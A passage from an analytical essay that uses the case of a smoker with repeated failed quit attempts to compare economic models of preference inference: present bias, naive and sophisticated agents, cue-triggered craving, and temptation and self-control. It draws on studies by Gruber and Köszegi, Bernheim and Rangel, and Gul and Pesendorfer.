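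Suppose the smoker's relapses are failures of execution. Withdrawal again involves 16 units of suffering, and the smoker always means to endure it, but 85% of attempts collapse at the start of step 2. The probability of six failures in a row is again 0.38. An attempt is now worthwhile only if 0.15 × (H − 16) is more than 1, so H must be above 22.7, with no upper limit. If each collapse instead comes halfway through withdrawal, after 8 units of suffering, H must be above 68. On this interpretation, painful failures are evidence of how badly the smoker wants to quit.

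But a relapse is not much like a slip of the hand, because the smoker has to find a cigarette and light it, and perhaps buy a packet first. A planning failure is more plausible. Someone might set a quit date without noticing that it falls in the week of a wedding where all their friends will be smoking.

The smoker's behavior after a failure would help an observer choose between explanations. People usually change their approach after a failure, whether they carried out the plan badly or the plan itself was wrong. Becker and Murphy's addict moves from the clinic to chewing gum to jogging. The smoker in the example bought nicotine patches all six times, which looks less like a search for a method that works but is still compatible with waiting for an easy month.

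### Whether a rational smoker would keep trying

The favourable calculation relied on the smoker knowing that 15% of attempts are easy, and on each attempt being independent of the last. If the difficulty of withdrawal were instead fixed for each smoker, the first attempt would reveal it. A smoker who found that the difficulty was 25, and whose H was lower, would have no reason to try again.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose the smoker starts out thinking it equally likely that 30% of attempts are easy and that none are. The chance of an easy first attempt is then 15%, as before. But each failure is also evidence that quitting is never easy for this smoker. The chance falls to 12.4% after one failure and 9.9% after two. A smoker with H = 20 needs a chance above 10%, and so should stop trying after the second failure. Even with H just under 25, the smoker should stop trying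 after the fourth.

A smoker who tries to quit six times must therefore either believe firmly that past failures are little guide to the next attempt, or start with a much more hopeful belief than this one. Orphanides and Zervos's theory can allow for the second, because it requires people to revise their beliefs correctly but not to start with accurate ones. It can explain over-optimistic beginners, such as the American teenagers Suranovic mentions, of whom only 5% expected to be smoking in five years, though about 75% still were. It has more trouble explaining optimism that survives repeated experience, since people who learn from their failures should become less hopeful, and the most hopeful should correct their beliefs the most.

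Persistence alone does not show that a smoker has failed to learn. A smoker with H = 20 can rationally start a seventh attempt while correctly expecting an 85% chance of failure. The rational account has trouble explaining the attempt if that smoker sincerely expects to succeed, but the record of attempts and relapses would look the same in both cases.

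## Present bias: planning to quit and then reversing the plan

A smoker's relapse after sincerely expecting to succeed is easier to explain if the smoker's priorities change in between. Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. A week before the quit date, withdrawal and the benefits of quitting are both in the future, and quitting may look worthwhile. On the day itself, withdrawal is immediate but the benefits are still in the future, so the smoker abandons the plan.

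In most models of this kind, a person's true preferences are their utilities before the present gets any extra weight. By that standard, quitting is better than continuing to smoke if H exceeds 17, even if the smoker never quits.

### Three ways of discounting the future

Strotz (1956) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that exponential discounting is the only kind under which people who keep reconsidering their plans will always stick to them. With any other kind, the relative weight of two future dates can change as they approach. Strotz thought most people are born giving too much weight to the near future, and mentioned people who decide to quit smoking after the weekend.

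He did not commit himself to a formula. Psychologists later found that a hyperbola fits the choices of people and animals better than an exponential curve does:

weight = 1 / (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 today. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to the $100. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews experiments that found such reversals in pigeons as well as people. Some pigeons would peck a key to avoid a later choice between a small immediate meal and a larger delayed one.

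Economists usually prefer quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is easier to work with. It gives the present a weight of 1 and anything later a weight of β × δ^delay. Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and a β below 1 reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion. Phelps and Pollak used this formula in 1968 to study transfers between generations, and David Laibson applied it to individuals in the 1990s.

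| Steps of delay | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Ainslie objects that the quasi-hyperbolic formula allows reversals only when the earlier reward is immediate. Many people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six, although none of these rewards was immediate. The difference matters less for the smoker, because withdrawal is immediate at the moment of relapse, so both formulas produce a reversal.

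### What the record implies if the smoker is naive

A naive person does not foresee the reversal and expects to carry out today's plan. Take hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. At step 1, the patches cost 1 now, withdrawal is one step away and the benefit is two steps away, so the smoker tries if

−1 − 16/2 + H/3 > 0

which means that H is above 27. At step 2, withdrawal is immediate and the benefit is one step away. The smoker relapses if

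−16 + H/2 < 0

which means that H is below 32. A naive smoker with H between 27 and 32 will therefore buy patches, fully intending to quit, and then go back to cigarettes. With H = 30, the plan is worth 1 at the outset, but once the smoker has the patches, going on is worth −1. These are the values in the gym example of Skalse and Abate.

The smoker reverses the plan because the benefit of quitting counts for less relative to withdrawal as withdrawal gets closer. At step 1, a unit of benefit counts two-thirds as much as a unit of withdrawal (1/3 against 1/2). At step 2, it counts only half as much.

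An observer who doesn't know k can repeat the calculation for any value. The smoker tries and then relapses if

(1 + 2k) × (1 + 16/(1 + k)) < H < 16 × (1 + k)

For k = 0.5, H must lie in a narrow range, from 23.3 to 24. For k = 2, it can lie anywhere from 31.7 to 48. If k is below about 0.40, the lower limit is above the upper one, and no value of H fits. Since the lower limit rises with k, every combination that fits has H above 22.3, well over the 17 at which quitting is worth its full cost.

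Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1 gives a different range for H, from 16 + 1/β to 16/β. With β = 0.5, H is between 18 and 32. H must again be above 17, because someone who discounts the future never gives the later benefit more weight than the earlier costs. If quitting looks worthwhile with the benefit discounted, it must also be worthwhile when the costs and the benefit count equally.

Under present bias, the attempts set a lower limit on H, and the relapses set only an upper limit. In the optimal-choice model, the relapses were the informative part of the record and the attempts were minor mistakes.

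Random mistakes weaken this conclusion but do not reverse it. The table assumes a naive smoker with k = 1 and α = 1, and an observer who initially considers the five values of H equally likely. The last column applies the earlier optimal-choice model, with known costs, to the same five values.

| H | Chance of an attempt | Chance of relapse after starting | Posterior, naive smoker | Posterior, optimal choice |
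|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | over 0.999 | 12% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.26 | over 0.999 | 11% | 48% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.998 | 4% | practically 0 |
| 28 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 55% | practically 0 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 18% | practically 0 |

The record is only about 4.5 times more probable with H = 28 than with H = 0, because a contented smoker with α = 1 still buys patches by mistake about a quarter of the time. With α = 2 such mistakes are rarer, and the ratio rises to about 600. So most of the observer's confidence that this smoker wants to quit comes from believing that people seldom set quit dates at random.

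Naivety can also explain the four times the smoker did not try. So far we have considered each opportunity separately, but a smoker who expects another one soon may prefer to wait. With k = 1 and H = 30, starting now is worth 1. Starting one step later looks better, at −1/2 − 16/3 + 30/4, or about 1.67. Starting now is better only if the next opportunity is at least nine steps away. Such a smoker might skip an ordinary Monday and try at New Year, when the next good occasion seems distant.

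O'Donoghue and Rabin analyse this kind of procrastination in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Naive people put off an unpleasant task because they wrongly believe they will do it tomorrow. Even a very small present bias can harm them greatly, since they may put the task off again and again.

The time left before quitting has a similar effect on intentions. With k = 1, a smoker approves of quitting ten steps from now if H is above 18.5, but approves of quitting today only if H is above 27. Many smokers should therefore intend to quit eventually but not soon. British survey answers fit this prediction, as more than twice as many smokers intended to quit as intended to quit within three months. However, a smoker with a good reason to wait would give the same answers.

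### Smokers who know about their bias

A sophisticated person has the same present bias but foresees its effects. With k = 1 and H = 30, a sophisticated smoker at step 1 knows that step 2 will end in relapse. Buying patches would only lose 1, so the smoker doesn't start. If H were above 32, the smoker would start and finish. Apart from random slips, a fully sophisticated smoker never makes an attempt that is bound to fail, so a smoker who has failed six times seems at least partly naive.

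If the observer assumes the smoker is fully sophisticated and attributes the attempts to noise, the record provides very little evidence about H. With k = 1 and α = 1, the record is about two-thirds as probable when H is 30 as when H is 0. The conclusion that the smoker wants to quit therefore depends on assuming that the smoker is naive as well as present-biased.

A smoker can also be partly naive, expecting some present bias in future but less than there will be. Suppose that the smoker discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5, and that H is again 30. The smoker will not go through with withdrawal at step 2, because 0.5 × 30 is 15, which is less than 16. But a smoker who believes that β will be 0.54 expects to go through with it, because 0.54 × 30 is 16.2. That small error is enough to lead to an attempt that will fail. With H = 20, the smoker would have to believe that β would be above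 0.8 to make the same mistake.

A sophisticated smoker would like a way to commit to the plan. Strotz called this precommitment, which means removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. Suppose a clinic holds a deposit and keeps it if the smoker relapses. In the example with k = 1 and H = 30, continuing the quit attempt at step 2 is worth −1, so any deposit larger than 1 makes relapse the worse choice. At step 1, the smoker values successful quitting at 1 after paying for the patches, and so would pay a fee of up to 1 for the arrangement. A naive smoker, or one without present bias, would see no need for it.

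Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make it less unpleasant not to smoke, from self-control devices, which make smoking less attractive. They mention one treatment of the second kind, in which smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. Nicotine patches are a quitting aid rather than a commitment device. Anyone trying to quit might want patches, but only someone who expected to be tempted would agree to tear up money. The patch purchases in the running example therefore do not show that the smoker expected to be tempted.

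Strotz was surprised that people do not precommit more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about the future and people's desire to keep their options open. Someone who may face a family crisis next month has a reason not to put down a large deposit now. Failing to use a commitment device is therefore only weak evidence of naivety.

A sophisticated person without such a device can settle for the best plan that he or she will follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. The smoker with H = 30 would then keep smoking. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute person, who keeps to the original plan whatever seems best later. A resolute smoker with H = 30 would quit. Smokers with the same bias and the same H can therefore quit, try and fail, or never try.

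Ainslie thinks that people can resist temptation without outside help if they treat today's choice as a precedent. Suppose that a cigarette gives 6 units of pleasure now, and that refusing it gives 10 units tomorrow. With k = 1, refusing is worth only 5 units today, so the smoker prefers to smoke. If the smoker believes that today's choice will also settle the next three days, four days of smoking are worth 12.5 units today and four days of refusing are worth about 12.8. The smoker then prefers to refuse, but only as long as he believes that one refusal will lead to others. Ainslie admits that researchers have studied this prediction much less than the ones about reversals and commitment.

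Awareness of one's future lack of self-control can also make matters worse, because a person who is sure to give in eventually has less reason to hold out today. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (2002), O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that this awareness can either reduce or increase overconsumption of an addictive product, depending on the circumstances. In the earlier paper, they suspected that it mostly helps, particularly with quitting, because someone who knows that tomorrow will be no different has less excuse to wait.

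### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The calculations so far assumed that the observer knew whether the smoker was naive. Evans and colleagues built a model that treats the person's type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated) as unknown, along with their utilities, beliefs, noise level and strength of discounting, and assigns a probability to each combination.

Their examples concern someone walking through a small town looking for lunch. A vegetarian cafe offers more total utility, but a donut store is more tempting at close range because its pleasure is immediate and its bad effects come later. The donut store has two branches, one near the starting point and another beside the shortest route to the cafe.

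A naive person takes the shortest route to the cafe, comes to the second donut store and goes in. Someone who simply preferred donuts would have gone to the other donut store, which was closer, and someone who simply preferred the cafe would have kept walking. A sophisticated person takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the second donut store. If there were no such route, this person would either go straight to the nearer donut store or, with a strong enough preference for the cafe, take the route past the donuts, correctly expecting to resist them.

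Under the model, a walk that ends at the second donut store implies that the walker is either naive or acting very randomly, assuming they know the town. If they are naive, they must value the cafe more than the donuts, or they wouldn't have headed for it. But they can't value it much more, or they would have resisted the donuts. The smoker's H has a lower and an upper limit for the same reasons.

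Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge similar walks. In Experiment 1, they showed 120 people two walks suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe, and told them that the walker knew the town. Participants then rated four explanations of another walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the walk ended at the donut store, and avoiding temptation highest when the walker took the detour.

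Temptation did less well as an explanation in Experiment 2, where participants had seen no earlier walks, did not know how well the walker knew the town, and wrote explanations in their own words. Thirty-one participants explained the donut walk and 40 explained the detour. They more often suggested mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences, for instance that the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut store or liked the second one better. In one version of the detour, the walker might have been heading to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

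The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. Temptation produces the observed walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, whereas a mistaken belief works with many utilities. Similarly, the smoker with k = 1 behaves as observed only if H is between 27 and 32. An observer with no other information should hesitate to give a single failed attempt such a specific explanation. Repetition reduces this concern somewhat, because a person who has walked to the closed noodle shop once should not make the same mistake six times.

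Experiment 3 was the closest to the smoker's case. Fifty people saw three walks by the same person, who went to the donut store twice and took the long detour to the cafe once, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the cafe. The model gave this preference a probability of 0.59, which rose when its prior gave less weight to very random behaviour. A model without present bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

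This support is weaker than the similar percentages make it look. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 points for the 54%, which puts an even split well within it, and the margin should be about 14 points if each of the 50 people gave a single answer. Also, one percentage is a model's confidence and the other is the share of people who chose an answer, so 54% could come from a group in which nearly everyone was undecided. The result does show that many people do not simply assume that a person prefers whatever they choose most often.

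The experiments test whether people untrained in these methods reason in a similar way to the model. They don't test whether the model finds anyone's real preferences, because the walkers were invented. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work. For smokers, that requires measuring present bias independently, as the field experiment in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* was designed to do.

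### The same response to taxes, and different advice

Gruber and Köszegi first tested whether smokers look ahead. They then built an alternative to Becker and Murphy's rational addiction model by adding quasi-hyperbolic discounting to it.

One study identified 68 increases in American states' cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 that took effect at least a month after they were passed. If smokers look ahead, they should begin to cut down during the wait.

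Cigarette sales were unsuitable for this test because people stocked up before tax increases. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to around 6. Gruber and Köszegi instead used birth records, which from 1989 recorded how much each mother smoked and covered roughly four million births a year.

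Mothers smoked less once their state had announced a tax increase, even before it took effect. An expected price rise of 10% was associated with a fall of about 1.8% in their smoking. The result held when Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, an adjustment that had reversed the finding of the older test. But women who have just given birth are an unusual group of smokers, and they may also have become less willing to admit to smoking. Later research has also cast some doubt on the effect. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, cite one paper that attributes it to other factors and three that found no response to future prices.

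Even if the effect is real, it cannot show which model is right, because an expected price rise makes smoking less worth continuing whether or not the smoker is present-biased. Comparing responses to price rises at different times in the future could in principle reveal β, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise for that. Their best estimate of the overall response was only 2.3 times its standard error.

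The models imply very different taxes. If smokers are rational, they have already taken the damage to their own health into account, and a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they are present-biased, they also harm their future selves in ways they would not have chosen in advance. Gruber and Köszegi call these harms internalities. They valued the lost years of life at about $30 per pack, around 100 times the usual estimates of the harm to other people.

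They calculated that with a mild bias (a β of 0.9 for a delay of one month), the best tax was at least $1 a pack higher than in the rational model. The average tax at the time was 65 cents. They assumed that smokers were sophisticated and expected the best tax for naive smokers to be higher still.

The size of this tax depends on treating the smoker's long-run preference as the one that counts, which is a moral judgement as well as an economic one. The case for having some tax depends less on that judgement. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, a small tax benefits a sophisticated smoker according to their preferences at every moment, including the moment of smoking. Today's self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less, because the last cigarette was barely worth having, and gains from the restraint the tax imposes on all later selves.

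### Why repeated failure might not cure naivety

Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that rational smokers would need so many attempts to learn how hard quitting is. They cite figures from 1993 showing that the average American smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. But the same objection applies to naive smokers, who should have noticed after six relapses that they abandon their plans to quit in the first days of withdrawal.

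Heidhues and colleagues reply that people may notice their failures and still misread them. In their model, people underestimate their present bias, never revise that estimate, and remember what they did but not exactly why. Someone who smokes more than they expected then looks for another explanation, and may decide that smoking greatly helps them concentrate or that it harms them less than it harms other people.

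This belief makes the person smoke more, which calls for still more explaining. The process stops when the exaggerated benefits fully account for the person's smoking. In the simplest version, the person ends up overestimating the benefit of smoking by

(β̂ − β) × κ / (1 − l)

Here β is the true bias, β̂ is what the person believes it to be, κ is the future harm from each unit smoked, and l is the weight the person gives to smoking's usual benefit rather than to how useful it seems that day. If β is 0.7, β̂ is 0.9, κ is 10 and l is 0.5, the person overestimates the benefit by 4 units. The harm from the last cigarette then outweighs its benefit by 2 units, even by the standards of the present-biased self who smokes it.

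By this stage the person predicts their own smoking correctly and so appears sophisticated. The mistake reappears when circumstances change. Heidhues and colleagues describe an employee who smokes heavily during a stressful project. The employee correctly expects to keep smoking until the project ends, but wrongly expects to quit afterwards. Similarly, a person may learn that they can't stick to one diet and still believe that the next one will work.

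Some of the best evidence comes from a study of payday borrowers by Allcott and colleagues. People with little experience of borrowing had an estimated β of 0.73 but believed that it was 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both figures were 0.86. Most of the gap closed because the estimated bias was milder among experienced borrowers. If experience had simply taught people about their bias, their belief should have fallen towards 0.73. Heidhues and colleagues argue that an economist would measure this pattern if borrowers had explained away their behaviour by exaggerating how much they needed the money. Experienced borrowers still overestimated how strongly they would respond to a reward for borrowing less.

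The evidence about smokers is less direct. Smokers are more likely than ex-smokers to believe that smoking helps them relax or concentrate, and that its risks do not apply to them. Those who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others, although the beliefs have little logical connection. Self-justification would produce this pattern. But people who really find that cigarettes help them concentrate are less likely to quit, which could explain part of the difference between smokers and ex-smokers.

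The theory helps explain the smoker's six failed attempts only if the attempts seemed different at the time. If circumstances never changed, as in the running example, the smoker would eventually foresee the relapse and stop buying patches. Real attempts happen in different circumstances, such as before a wedding, after a promotion or during a pregnancy, and the smoker may expect each one to succeed.

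Misreading the failures can also change H, the value the smoker places on having quit. A smoker who began with H = 30 but now believes that cigarettes are essential for work may have an H of only 20. With k = 1, that is too low for another attempt, so the smoker stops trying. An observer who sees only the later opportunities couldn't distinguish this smoker from one who had never wanted to quit.

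## Craving as a malfunction and craving as a preference

Present bias explains why a smoker might abandon an attempt to quit when withdrawal begins, but many relapses come later. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) points out that addicts often return to a drug after the worst of withdrawal is over, sometimes after years of determined abstinence. Present bias would make a cigarette attractive every day, whereas these relapses tend to follow particular events, such as stress, a small taste of the drug, or a visit to a place where the person used to take it. Veterans addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less than other young male addicts, perhaps because they met fewer reminders of the drug at home.

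Some economists model craving as a malfunction in decision-making. The smoker's true preference is then what he or she would choose without the malfunction, and a relapse may not be evidence of that preference. Others model craving as part of what the smoker cares about. The true preference is then a single ranking that takes into account which options are available as well as which one is chosen, and a relapse is the best available response to a strong temptation.

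### A "hot" mode that overrides preference

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that they understand this and try to manage it. At any moment, a person in their model is in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode, people choose what they most prefer, taking into account that they may later lose control. In the hot mode, they always take the drug, whatever they prefer. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on past use, luck, and choices such as whether to spend the evening in a bar or at home.

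Suppose that the hot mode strikes at the start of step 2 in 80% of the smoker's attempts. In the other 20%, the smoker stays in the cold mode and goes through withdrawal if H is above 16. An attempt is then worth

−1 + 0.2 × (H − 16)

This is positive when H is above 21. In the hot mode, a smoker with H = 22 relapses as often as one with H = 200, so an observer can't tell them apart by their relapses. The probability of six failures in a row is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

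The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for failures of execution, but Bernheim and Rangel can also explain why a relapse involves several deliberate steps. A cue can trigger the search for a drug as well as its use, much as a smell can send someone looking for food.

The lower limit of 21 depends on the third premise, because a smoker who did not foresee the hot mode would try to quit whenever H was above 17. It also depends on when the craving strikes. If it came only after withdrawal was over, the smoker would endure the full loss of 17 for a one-in-five chance of keeping the benefit, so trying would be worthwhile only if H were above 85. Many smokers who relapse late probably underestimated the danger, rather than having an H that high.

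The model can also explain the four times the smoker did not try. With H = 25, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of the hot mode is below 89%, so the smoker might sensibly not try during a month full of parties. Avoiding cues such as bars would also make an attempt more valuable. If it cut the chance of the hot mode from 80% to 60%, the value of an attempt would rise from 0.8 to 2.6.

As with naive present bias, the observer has to assume that the attempts are not random mistakes. The whole record is only about 2.4 times more probable if H is 25 than if H is 0 when α = 1, but about 40 times more probable when α = 2.

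### Wanting without liking

Bernheim and Rangel call the hot mode a malfunction because of evidence about dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. In experiments with monkeys, a cue appeared a few seconds before a reward. At first the monkeys' dopamine system responded to the reward. After many trials it responded to the cue instead, and more strongly when the reward was larger. Bernheim and Rangel interpret this response as a forecast of pleasure. Addictive drugs, including nicotine, activate the dopamine system directly, so the brain learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. People can try to override the resulting impulse, but they cannot consciously correct the forecast.

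The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish this impulse, which they call "wanting", from the pleasure, which they call "liking". They measured liking in rats by their facial expressions when tasting something sweet or sour. Neither stimulating the dopamine system nor suppressing it changed these expressions. Injecting amphetamine into one part of the system made rats want a reward more without making them like it more. In people, drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the pleasure that users of amphetamine and nicotine reported.

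The human result supports the hot mode only indirectly. It shows that pleasure can survive when the dopamine system is blocked, whereas a smoker in the hot mode has a strong impulse without matching pleasure. The evidence for impulse without pleasure comes mainly from rats, which are much less able than people to override an impulse. Bernheim and Rangel mention that more educated smokers are far more likely to succeed in quitting, although education has little to do with whether smokers want to quit or how often they try. This suggests that success depends on something other than H, but that could be money or having fewer friends who smoke.

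Berridge and Aldridge put the distinction in terms of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, and experienced utility is how good the outcome feels. They argue that a cue can raise decision utility without raising experienced utility or the utility the person predicts or remembers. An observer who infers preferences from choices alone measures decision utility, so during a craving the estimate would be accurate but would not show what the smoker values.

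In *The Role of Pavlovian Bias in Smoking Cessation Success and Neurocognitive Alterations*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for a related effect in 86 young smokers who were trying to quit, testing them before and after a five-week clinic in Seoul. Pavlovian bias is the tendency to approach things associated with reward and hold back from things associated with punishment, even when doing the opposite would get a better result. To win money or avoid an electric shock, the smokers had to learn when to press a button and when not to. Before the clinic, they got 80% of trials right when winning required a press, but only 66% when it required doing nothing.

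The strength of this bias did not predict who would quit (p = 0.68). Smokers who attended the clinic more often were more likely to quit, but attendance made less difference for those with a strong bias (p = 0.031). Lee and colleagues treat attendance as a measure of motivation and conclude that the bias undermines efforts to quit. That would make sense if an automatic impulse matters only to someone who is trying to resist it. But attendance is a poor measure of motivation if smokers stop coming once they have relapsed. The same analysis also found that more impulsive smokers were more likely to quit, which is surprising and a reason for caution about the other results.

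Lee and colleagues also found that the bias towards reward increased among smokers who quit, but not among those who kept smoking. If abstinence causes the increase, the risk of relapse may grow just as withdrawal eases. But the task involved money and shocks, so it cannot show whether anyone who relapsed did so against their own preference.

### Inferring the preferences of two systems

Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's addicts, the simulated people in Peysakhovich's donut and kale example can always resist temptation at a price. They choose the action *a* with the highest value of

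r₂(*a*) − ψ × (highest available r₁ − r₁(*a*))

Here r₂ is the deliberate system's reward, r₁ is the automatic system's reward, and ψ is the cost of overriding the automatic system.

Ordinary inference looks for a single reward function, and here it produced one in which these people liked donuts. Peysakhovich corrected the method by having the observer guess both reward functions at once. For each pair of guesses, the observer works out the compromise such a person would follow, calculates the probability of every observed step, and keeps the pair that makes all the walks together most probable.

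One set of walks can reveal two sets of preferences because the balance between the systems changes with distance. In the simulation, the automatic system discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.6 and the deliberate system by 0.99. With ψ = 5, a person choosing a snack to eat now or one step ahead picks the donut. Two steps ahead, the person picks the smoothie, which is worth about −0.82, over the donut, at −0.98. Peysakhovich had walks from every starting point, and so had choices at many distances. The smoker's record has only two stages, and patches are the most expensive thing involved in the first.

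The correction also depends on assuming correctly whether the automatic system is naive or sophisticated. A naive system expects to get the donut later, so each step away from it takes effort, and the simulated person stays well away from it. A sophisticated system expects not to get it, so the person can pass one step away. When Peysakhovich analysed sophisticated people as if they were naive, the method made the same mistake as ordinary inference. Treating naive people as sophisticated was a less serious error, and the estimates still ranked the two snacks correctly for each system.

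### Temptation as part of the preference

Almost the same formula appears in an economic theory that has no malfunction in it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger at noon. They ask how this person would rank menus, meaning sets of options to choose from later. In standard theory, an extra option can never make a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer allow it to do so by being tempting, and show that under certain assumptions the value of a menu is

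max(u + v) − max v

The function u, called commitment utility, measures how good an option is when it is the only one available. The function v measures how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. If a different option is the most tempting, resisting it leaves the person worse off by the difference in v between the two options.

For a smoker at step 2 with H = 30, abstaining is worth 30 − 16 = 14. So let u be 14 for abstaining and 0 for smoking, and let v be 0 for abstaining. The table compares two levels of temptation.

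| | v(smoke) = 20 | v(smoke) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| u + v from abstaining | 14 | 14 |
| u + v from smoking | 20 | 10 |
| What the smoker does | Smokes | Abstains |
| Utility with cigarettes available | 20 − 20 = 0 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Utility with cigarettes removed | 14 | 14 |
| Most the smoker would pay to have them removed | 14 | 10 |

The second smoker would pay 10 to remove cigarettes they won't smoke, because resisting them is hard. A present-biased smoker who was certain to resist would pay nothing. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, designed an experiment to identify people like the second smoker, in which an interesting story tempted participants during a tedious task.

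Gul and Pesendorfer see one consistent ranking behind the first smoker's plan and relapse, even though the smoker seems to have changed his or her mind. Abstaining with no cigarettes around is worth 14, smoking when they are around is worth 0, and resisting them is worth 14 − 20 = −6. Early in the day the smoker would choose the first option. Once there are cigarettes on the table, only the other two are left, and smoking ranks higher.

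In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) describe a smoker who has decided to quit and thrown away the last packet, but then accepts a cigarette from a friend. When the friend's spouse objects, the friend replies that the smoker's self of yesterday wanted to quit, but today's self was happy to accept. Gul and Pesendorfer think this is a bad defence because the offer clearly harmed the smoker, and accepting it showed only that refusing had become too hard.

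In *Harmful Addiction*, past consumption makes temptation stronger. Gul and Pesendorfer call a choice compulsive if the person would have chosen differently had they been able to commit in advance, and a drug addictive if taking more of it leads to compulsive choices in more situations. The two columns of the table could describe the same smoker after a week of smoking and after a week without. For some parameter values, the theory predicts a cycle in which drug use rises, the person enters a clinic that makes the drug unavailable, and use then rises again. This resembles repeated failure, but the person foresees the relapse and enters the clinic for a temporary rest from temptation. Nicotine patches don't offer that rest because they leave cigarettes within reach.

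### What a failed attempt implies about temptation

If the strength of temptation is constant and known, neither smoker in the table makes an attempt that fails. The first doesn't buy the patches, because he or she would lose their price and gain nothing. The second buys them and quits, for a net gain of 3. Failed attempts require random temptation, which Gul and Pesendorfer deliberately excluded from their original theory to keep it close to the standard one.

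Suppose, then, that v(smoke) turns out to be 20 in 80% of attempts and 10 in the rest, and that the smoker learns which only after buying the patches. Leaving H unknown again, the smoker resists the weaker temptation if H is above 26, and an attempt is worth

−1 + 0.2 × (H − 26)

This is positive when H is above 31. The limit is 10 higher than in the hot-mode example because even a successful attempt now includes the disutility of resisting. H also cannot be above 36, because such a smoker would resist the stronger temptation too and never relapse. Both models produce failure 80% of the time, but the hot-mode model implies that H is above 21, while this one implies that it is between 31 and 36. The second range depends on the strength of the temptations, which the observer cannot see.

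A smoker's willingness to pay may not separate the two accounts either. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) shows that any ranking of menus that fits the theory of costly self-control with random temptation also fits a model in which the person sometimes gives in and otherwise resists without effort. For example, the smoker with v(smoke) = 10 always abstains and values a menu that includes cigarettes at 4. A smoker who gave in 71% of the time and abstained effortlessly otherwise would expect about the same value from that menu (0.29 × 14 ≈ 4). Both would pay 10 to have the cigarettes removed, the first to avoid a struggle and the second to avoid a probable relapse.

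### Planners, doers and successive selves

Other models divide the person into parts with different aims. Peysakhovich describes a planner-doer model by Thaler and Shefrin in which a far-sighted planner can influence a doer only by changing what the doer finds rewarding. *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control*, by Fudenberg and Levine, presents a similar model in which a short-run self cares only about immediate rewards.

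At step 2, a doer of this kind sees 16 units of withdrawal and no benefit. If the planner loses ψ units of utility for each unit of the doer's reluctance it overcomes, continuing the attempt is worthwhile only when H is above 16 × (1 + ψ). This is the same condition as for a hyperbolic discounter with k equal to ψ. With ψ = 1, the threshold is 32, so a smoker with H = 30 relapses in both models. But a planner who knows ψ will not buy the patches, so a failed attempt again requires a surprise, such as an unusually reluctant doer.

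Ainslie objects to models that assume people have an extra source of willpower. He argues that a good model must explain how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it, using only the prospects that matter to them at that moment. His idea of treating today's choice as a precedent amounts to a bargain in which today's self cannot make future selves keep their side.

A smoker's trust in the bargain can therefore decide whether an attempt succeeds. In the earlier example, refusing today's cigarette loses 1 unit in today's values, but gains about 1.33 if it leads the smoker to refuse on the next three days too. The smoker should refuse only if more than 75% confident that this will happen. Someone who is 80% confident holds out, but if one lapse at a party lowers that confidence to 70%, the attempt ends, even though neither H nor the pleasure of smoking has changed.

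A single cigarette can thus lead to a complete relapse, and each failed attempt can make the next one harder. This does not easily explain a smoker who tries six times, unless each attempt brings a new reason for confidence, such as a different method or a significant date. The account also has no planner or cold mode whose wishes automatically count as the smoker's own. *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) accepts that arousal makes whatever it is directed at more rewarding, but it attributes many short-term preferences to something more general, so the hot mode would be at most part of the explanation.

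### Who decides which choices are mistakes

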